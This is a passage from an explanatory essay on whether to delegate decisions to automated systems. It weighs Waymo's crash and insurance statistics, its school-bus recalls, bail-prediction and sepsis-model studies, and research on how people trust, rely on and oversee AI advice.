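| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The table's last two columns are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The most impressive figure, 95%, therefore depends on only three crashes.

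A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more just as rarely. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is therefore about 85% to 99% below the human rate.

That range accounts for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for mistakes in the comparison. Such mistakes would have to be large to matter. Even if human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes instead of 58, the upper end of the range would be only 30% of the human rate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report records a serious injury or a death, and marks the case as unknown if it can't obtain the report. Counting two more crashes as serious would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

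### How Waymo matches its cars with human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo applied the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, and their mileage comes from state estimates.

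The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

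Waymo's researchers restrict the human crash data to passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis operate, and leave out freeways. Crash rates also vary within a county, so they weight each part of it by how much Waymo drives there. For example, human drivers might have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be 5.

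The weighting can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if the taxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

Another adjustment raises the human figures. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the 68% they do report has to be scaled up:

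$$\text{benchmark} = \frac{\text{police-reported rate}}{1 - 0.32}$$

Waymo compares its injury crash rate with a human benchmark of 3.77, which includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported human crashes of those kinds would make its cars look worse than they are.

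The Waymo team also sorted the crashes in its 56.7-million-mile study into 11 types. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% interval, 87% to 99%), and no type of crash was significantly more common. The second finding is weak evidence for the rarer types, because a real increase could have gone undetected.

The size of the benefit has stayed about the same as the service has grown. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, close to the 82% that Waymo reports over 38 times the distance. The study found only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all severities, and mixed results for crashes with any damage at all. The size of the benefit therefore depends on which outcome is measured,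 and injuries are a better choice than minor damage.

### What an independent reanalysis found

Waymo supplies the mileage data, chooses the method and employs most of the people who apply it. Quartz reports that critics have called for more independent evaluations. The best response so far is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) analyses crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

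Three researchers read the companies' description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged that 22% of 736 incidents were, or might be, worth reporting. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles.

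By this method, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The agreement with Waymo's own figure is reassuring because the two methods handle unreported crashes so differently. But the mileage data still came from Waymo, and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective.

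Waymo's safety results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on two crashes.

In San Francisco, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo divides human injury rates by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes. Doing the same to the IIHS team's rates makes them roughly comparable to Waymo's benchmarks, although the two sets cover different years.

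| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS rate, after the same correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 |

Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are almost identical to those of Teoh and colleagues, but its benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and didn't weight it by where the taxis drive, which probably explains much of the gap. Waymo's approach is sounder in principle, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. Still, San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. With the lower benchmark there, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%, and the taxis would still be much safer than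 average human drivers.

### Empty cars, missing freeways and average drivers

A driverless taxi can crash while empty, with no occupant to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that reports driverless crashes, Jang (2026) found that 28% of fairly severe crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

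Jang measured how severe crashes are, not how often they happen, so Waymo's reduction in injury crashes doesn't shrink by 42%. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the benefit. An empty car that injures nobody also benefits the public, unless empty journeys add enough traffic to cancel that benefit.

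The comparison covers only the roads where Waymo has enough mileage. Freeways aren't among them, so Waymo's record doesn't support giving its software authority there. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. In 2026 NHTSA announced a Waymo recall because the software might drive into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

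The average human driver is also an easy standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo's taxis with that average shows what happens when they replace the driving people do now. Testing whether the software drives as well as a careful person would require a benchmark based on sober, attentive drivers, and nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

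Waymo uses a model of an attentive human driver to assess individual crashes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The comparison starts from "this same situation", but a careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the software is meant to behave near schools.

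The record also combines mileage from every version of the software since the service began. Splitting the mileage by version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. An institution that wants to limit authority to one version, as the arguments about model updates suggest, can't get a serious-injury rate for that version from these data.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injuries.

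Waymo had no injury claims over a distance in which human drivers would have had about four. Waymo describes this as having "completely eliminated" injury claims, but a system with a true claim rate as high as about 70% of the human rate could plausibly have had none over that distance.

A follow-up study of 25 million miles is much more informative. Waymo had 9 property claims and 2 injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26, so claims were 88% and 92% lower. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as 72%, which is still large. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars alone can't explain the result.

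People claim against the driver they hold responsible, so this measure leaves out most crashes in which someone else hits a Waymo. It therefore reflects how often the software is at fault better than crash counts do. But the study isn't fully independent, since Swiss Re worked with Waymo and three of the authors also wrote Waymo's crash studies.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have included about one fatal crash. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result.

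At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, not counting cases with missing police reports. If none was fatal, the record would be good evidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. If all three were, chance could easily explain the difference, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo's taxis have now driven nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national rate that includes freeways.

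Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate plausible, since the software doesn't drive drunk or speed. However, the simulations covered only crashes that people caused, so they don't measure how often the software would cause crashes that people wouldn't.

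### Where the benefit is smaller

Waymo's taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the total for human drivers.

Separating the crashes by which car hit which suggests that the 48% does not reflect a weakness in the software. Among two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, though the interval just includes no difference. Jang similarly estimates that in the more severe rear-end crashes, a driverless car hits another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hits it, while for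 human drivers the two are equally common.

Other people's driving causes most of the remaining crashes, and better software can prevent only some of these. The software could still be contributing by braking suddenly and unexpectedly. Jang found that driverless cars were standing still in 52% of the crashes in which they were hit from behind, compared with 65% for human drivers. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure how sharply a moving car brakes.

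### Stopped school buses

Crash statistics leave out dangerous acts that hurt no one. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo passed a stopped bus in Georgia. The regulator noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

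The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 of its own vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop sign. The recall consisted of a software update, which Waymo said it had finished by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service near schools because it believed the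 fixes were enough.

By late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by Waymo cars, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings on one from 12 January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote employee to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The software was unsure and referred the case to a person, as a good system should, but the employee wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past.

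According to Lung and Carlson (2026), *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, none of the incidents involved a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its vehicles were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, since the NTSB found that five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. But a fair comparison would need the share of stopped buses that Waymo vehicles and human drivers each pass illegally, and a count of Waymo's violations gives only part of that.

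The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child, there is about a 97% chance that 32 such passes will hit nobody. A fleet 100 times the size, with the same fault, would make 3,200 illegal passes and hit about three children. Its average safety record could still look good, because three more serious crashes would hardly change it in a fleet that large.

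A software fault is also easier to prevent than the same mistake made by scattered human drivers, because every car has the fault and will repeat it whenever the conditions recur. Once an operator knows where a system fails, it can withdraw the system's authority there until it has shown that the fix works. Waymo did this for freeway construction zones. According to another NHTSA recall notice, it also tightened its weather limits because of a fault that could send cars into standing water, while it prepared a permanent remedy. The Austin district had asked Waymo to do the same during the hours when school buses run, but Waymo relied instead on an update it hadn't yet shown to work on the road.

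In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Austin alone had recorded about one violation a week in the autumn and winter, so more than 20 school weeks without a violation would be strong evidence of a real change. But a violation may not lead to a citation, so the regulator will have to check the bus cameras' records. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents.

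### When the decision hides the outcome

Waymo's record has a great advantage over bail records because a crash is visible whatever the software decided. A court learns how released defendants behave, but not how jailed ones would have behaved. This problem, called selective labels, arose in the Wisconsin experiment.

If a program recommends releasing people whom judges have jailed, those people may be safe to release, or the program may lack information the judges had, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Nobody can tell from the records which explanation is right.

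Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied about 758,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013, in which judges released roughly 74% of defendants. They trained a program to predict from a defendant's record and current charges who would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

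Their method uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while cases reach judges more or less at random. In a simple example, lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants:

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 100 |
| Lenient judges, with the program jailing 100 more | 800 | 85 |

The program in the last row starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judges released and jails the 100 it ranks as most likely to miss court. All 900 were actually released, so everyone's outcome is known. If 50 of those 100 missed court, 85 absences remain among the other 800 people, which is 15 fewer than the strict judges had with the same number released.

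In the New York data, the program reduced missed court dates by as much as stricter judges did, with at most about half as many extra detentions. The judges' mistakes were also concentrated among the highest-risk defendants. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if the program made every decision. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7%. With the same rate of missed court dates, the number of people in jail would fall by up to 41.9%.

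These headline figures depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. That comparison can only test *extra* detentions, whereas a program in full control would also release people whom even lenient judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how those people would behave from released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed someone for a good reason that the records don't show, the estimate would be too optimistic. The researchers tested for this and found that such hidden reasons could not easily account for the gains, but no analysis of these records can rule those reasons out.

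Even the narrower comparison fails if lenient judges see easier cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges in the same courts at similar times. Judges may also care about more than missed court dates, whatever the law requires. When the researchers looked at new arrests, violent crime and racial disparities instead, they found that the program could do better than the judges on these too, which makes it less likely that judges were simply pursuing other aims.

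The result comes from a simulation, and the program never had authority over real defendants. The randomised bail study in Wisconsin found no such advantage, but it tested a much simpler formula in a different place. Together, the two studies make it reasonable to think that a well-trained program could improve bail decisions, but not to assume that any given program will. The method may be the most useful part for an institution considering delegation. A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness already has the data to try it, if applicants reach the officers roughly at random.

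### A sepsis model that failed at a hospital

A developer's performance figures may not hold at the institution that uses the system. Epic, whose software keeps medical records for many American hospitals, also sold a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians still decided what to do. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before researchers outside the company published a large test of it.

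In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing.

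At the alert level the researchers tested, every 1,000 hospital stays would have produced these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 22 | 159 |
| Model gave no alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It gave alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for someone who had sepsis. Clinicians had already recognised many of these cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time, which is about one useful warning in every 38 alerts. Staff who get so many needless alerts may start to ignore the useful ones.

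The study covered one hospital, and Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to local conditions, as it expected hospitals to do before relying on it. Epic described the intended use fairly, but the need for local tuning also meant that hospitals couldn't tell from Epic's published figures how well the model would work for them. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

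Another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests why such figures can look too good. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model again and varied how late in the stay it could make its prediction. On the same scale as before, it scored 87% when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that recorded what doctors had already begun to suspect. A hospital that tests a model on old records therefore has to use only data from before the point when a warning would no longer have given staff new information.

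## Studies of when people trust and delegate to AI

People's trust in a system affects how closely they check its work, and therefore how many of its errors reach customers, even though it doesn't make the system more reliable. Suppose a refund system gets 30 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the clerk who approves its decisions catches 60% of the errors, leaving 12. A new version gets only 10 wrong, but the clerk trusts it more and catches only 10% of them, leaving 9. The new version makes two-thirds fewer errors, but the number that reach customers falls by only a quarter. If it had made 15 errors and the clerk had still caught 10%, 13 or 14 would have reached customers, more than with the old version.

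Too little trust also does harm, because people then overrule good decisions. Lee and See describe accidents and losses from both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

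### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the reasons for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A clerk might trust the refund system because it has been right all month, because she knows it checks delivery records, or because the supplier built it for small domestic orders.

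Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. If the clerk knows only the system's record, its first bad decision may make no sense to her. If she also knows that it can't read photographs of damaged goods, she can see why it failed and where it will probably fail again.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* and distinguished three types of trust by their source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task and the workload, and learned trust comes from experience of the system.

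Of these, learned trust is the most likely to match the system's reliability, provided that people find out whether the system was right and that past cases resemble the next ones. Disposition reflects the person, and a busy afternoon can make a clerk rely on the system more without making it any better. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape people's trust before they have any direct experience. A system's reputation is useful if it is based on results for similar refunds, but may be worthless if it is based on a famous brand or an older version.

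The wording of a system's advice can also affect how people react to it. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users preferred phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A supplier could therefore win over more users by rewording the advice without making it more accurate.

Sceptical people don't necessarily make vigilant reviewers. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. That explanation is speculative, but the result is a good reason to test whether reviewers catch errors instead of asking about their attitudes.

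### After a visible mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People were less willing to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human forecaster after both made the same mistake.

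Losing trust in software after one error can be reasonable, because a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, as it did when Waymo's cars passed school buses. But Dietvorst and colleagues found people going back to a forecaster who made more errors overall, which one error doesn't justify.

Aversion to algorithms may lead to worse forecasts outside the laboratory too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors, but this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

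Correcting a system can lower people's trust in it even when its accuracy hasn't changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a simulated system that found objects in images. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes drawn around the objects. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Believing that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. Participants in every group thought it was getting worse, though its accuracy stayed constant.

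Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more subjective task, choosing the words that best indicate a text's topic. Correcting the system had no such effect here. All the groups thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

People who approve every decision in a pilot are in much the same position as the participants who corrected boxes. After months of fixing errors, they may sincerely but wrongly report that the system is getting worse or better. An institution should base promotion on counted errors and use reviewers' impressions only as a reason to look more closely.

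### Carrying trust from one task to another

A general-purpose AI model can handle refunds, translate complaints and write product descriptions, but it may be much more reliable at some of these jobs than at others. Pak (2017) noted in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that earlier research had not compared trust across domains within a single study. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests whether people's experience with an AI on one task affects what they expect of it on the next.

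The 240 participants, all American adults, worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then learned the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

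Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 90% of the time would expect it to be 12 to 16 points more accurate on grammar than someone who finished at 50% would.

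Part of this link could arise because some people give high ratings throughout. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted what participants expected next, in a statistical model that left out their stated beliefs. Because the tasks came in random order, this is good evidence that experience with the AI changed their expectations.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. People could not have known that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately, and a system that is good at one task may well be good at another, so some carryover is a reasonable first guess. It becomes dangerous when an institution acts on it, for instance by letting a system decide refunds because staff like its translations.

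Participants also changed their minds slowly within each task. In the Bayesian model that the researchers used, a person's belief *m* should change after each result by

$$\frac{f-m}{n_0+t}$$

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of results seen so far, including this one, and $n_0$ is the weight of the person's initial opinion, expressed as a number of earlier results. Suppose a clerk expects the system to be right 80% of the time, and gives that opinion the weight of nine results. One error should lower her estimate to 72%, and one success should raise it to 82%. On average, participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the formula prescribes.

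If the system gets only 3 of 10 requests right, the clerk should lower her estimate of its accuracy to about 54%. If she lowered it by only half as much as she should, she would still expect about 67%. A short trial can therefore leave staff far too confident in a poor system, even when they see every result.

This slow updating seems to conflict with the finding that people lose confidence quickly after an algorithm errs. However, the estimate combines reactions to successes and failures, so people could still react more strongly to failures. It also depends on how participants said one right or wrong answer would change their opinion, and in the strictest analysis fewer than half the trials had responses consistent enough to use.

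Rating the AI 10 points higher raised participants' odds of delegating by about 21%, while 10 points more confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. Chance could explain the difference in size between these effects, although Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the main driver. Before seeing the AI perform, participants rated it about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Those who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

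### Expert quiz players and their AI teammates

Delegating a decision differs from accepting advice, because the person who delegates hasn't seen the answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same people. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games alongside 16 AI agents. Before each round, every team picked two agents, which it knew only by nickname.

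In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues that got easier, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. After a wrong answer, the whole team could lose points and be shut out of the question. Teams could guard against this by muting an AI, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

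Gor and colleagues recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an AI answer unsupervised. They estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Together the teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. They were too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, by an average of almost ten questions.

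Some of that delay was unavoidable, since a team usually had to see an AI fail before it had a reason to mute it. A quiz team can safely learn this way because it loses only a few points per error. For decisions that can kill someone, an institution has to learn from tests or supervised cases instead.

In the other part of the game, teams agreed on their own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to take advice.

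| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Better of its two AIs on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where this was possible, and missed a correct AI answer in 3.9%. Both rates are low, but they represent only about 10 errors of the first type and 20 or 30 of the second.

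The result is better than Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of human-AI teams would suggest. The quiz favoured teamwork because its writers designed questions to suit the different strengths of people and AI. The AIs' accuracy on the question set ranged from 30% to 80%, so the strongest one might have done nearly as well alone as the teams did.

Agreement from an AI sometimes misled the players badly. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. Institutions that use a second AI system to reassure a human reviewer should expect the same problem, especially if both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

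Players also judged explanations partly by the wrong features. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation reflected an understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the AI was right, and its ratings of the reasoning did so with 72% accuracy. The best predictors of which explanation players chose included whether it contained quotations and how closely its wording resembled the question's. Grounding in specific evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. A clerk could therefore approve a fluent explanation that repeats a customer's words, even if it is no more likely to be correct.

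Still, on the hardest questions, players got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27% to 75% over the rounds. They were experts and found out quickly whether each answer was right. A clerk who approves a refund may never find out whether that was the right decision, so she would have much less feedback to learn from.

### Following advice too often, or at the wrong times

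Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. By that definition, anyone who accepts a wrong recommendation has over-relied on the system, even if nothing in the case suggested an error. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition confuses two faults. A person may follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or follow it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases.

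They look only at cases in which the person and the system initially disagree, and define reliance as the share of these in which the person adopts the system's answer. They then compare three scores. *R* is the best score anyone could achieve with the information available. $R_\gamma$ is the best score possible for someone who follows the system at this person's actual rate, $\gamma$. *B* is the person's actual score. The loss divides into two parts:

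$$R - B = \underbrace{(R - R_\gamma)}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{(R_\gamma - B)}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

Suppose a clerk and a refund system disagree on 200 requests, and exactly one of them is right each time. The system is right on 90 of the 100 ordinary requests, and the clerk is right on 80 of the 100 that involve damaged goods. The best policy is to follow the system on every ordinary request and the clerk on every request involving damaged goods, which gets 170 right.

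| Policy | Share of disagreements in which the clerk follows the system | Right out of 200 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the system on ordinary requests only | 50% | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow it at random half the time | 50% | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Follow it on all ordinary requests and 60 damaged items | 80% | 134 | 36 | 0 |
| Follow it at random 80% of the time | 80% | 106 | 36 | 28 |
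| Always follow it | 100% | 110 | 60 | 0 |

The clerk in the second row follows the system exactly as often as she should, yet gets 70 more requests wrong than necessary. Telling her to trust it more or less would hardly help, because as long as she chooses at random when to follow it, she will get between 90 and 110 right. She needs to know which requests the system handles badly. The clerk in the third row already knows this, and only needs to follow the system less often on damaged goods.

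If the shop can identify damaged goods in advance, it can get the best result by sending them to clerks, as with the earlier refund system that failed only on gift-card orders. Then nobody has to judge case by case when to trust the system.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's advice failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this only slightly reduced their performance, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

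The method depends on estimating the best achievable score, which is difficult when every case is different. The main analysis uses the experiment's own results to find the best choices, so it overstates how well even an ideal decision-maker could do on new cases. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty tested novices and seven used simulated AI, so the studies are weak evidence about how an experienced nurse or loan officer would behave. Raees and Papangelis also warn that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

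### What usage records and surveys can't show

Records of everyday use cover far more people than experiments do, over longer periods. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer steps but interrupted it more often. This could have been a sensible change from routine approval to watching for trouble, but the records alone can't show whether it was.

Experienced users may differ from new ones because some kinds of users are more likely to quit. Suppose 30 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, and 40 of the other 70 later stop using the agent. Half of the remaining 60 users now approve everything, though nobody's habits have changed. Following the same people over time avoids this problem, but the agent may improve in the meantime, and users may give it easier or harder work.

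A log records a click on "approve" but not whether the person read what they approved. It also may not show whether an interruption prevented a disaster or stopped the agent from doing something correct. To find out whether users approved and interrupted the right actions, a researcher would need someone independent to judge a random sample of both. Even a perfect record of growing autonomy shows only what users were willing to permit. They may have been right to permit it, or they may not yet have seen the rare failure that would change their minds.

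Researchers can use surveys to learn why people defer to a system, which they can't learn from logs, but people don't always know how they behave. A clerk who sincerely says she checks every recommendation may spend five seconds on each. A survey about AI in general is also poor evidence about a particular system, since someone may accept AI advice on spelling but ignore it on medicines. The shop learns more by recording a clerk's own answer, the system's answer, her final decision and the correct outcome, as the quiz researchers did.

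### When human review works

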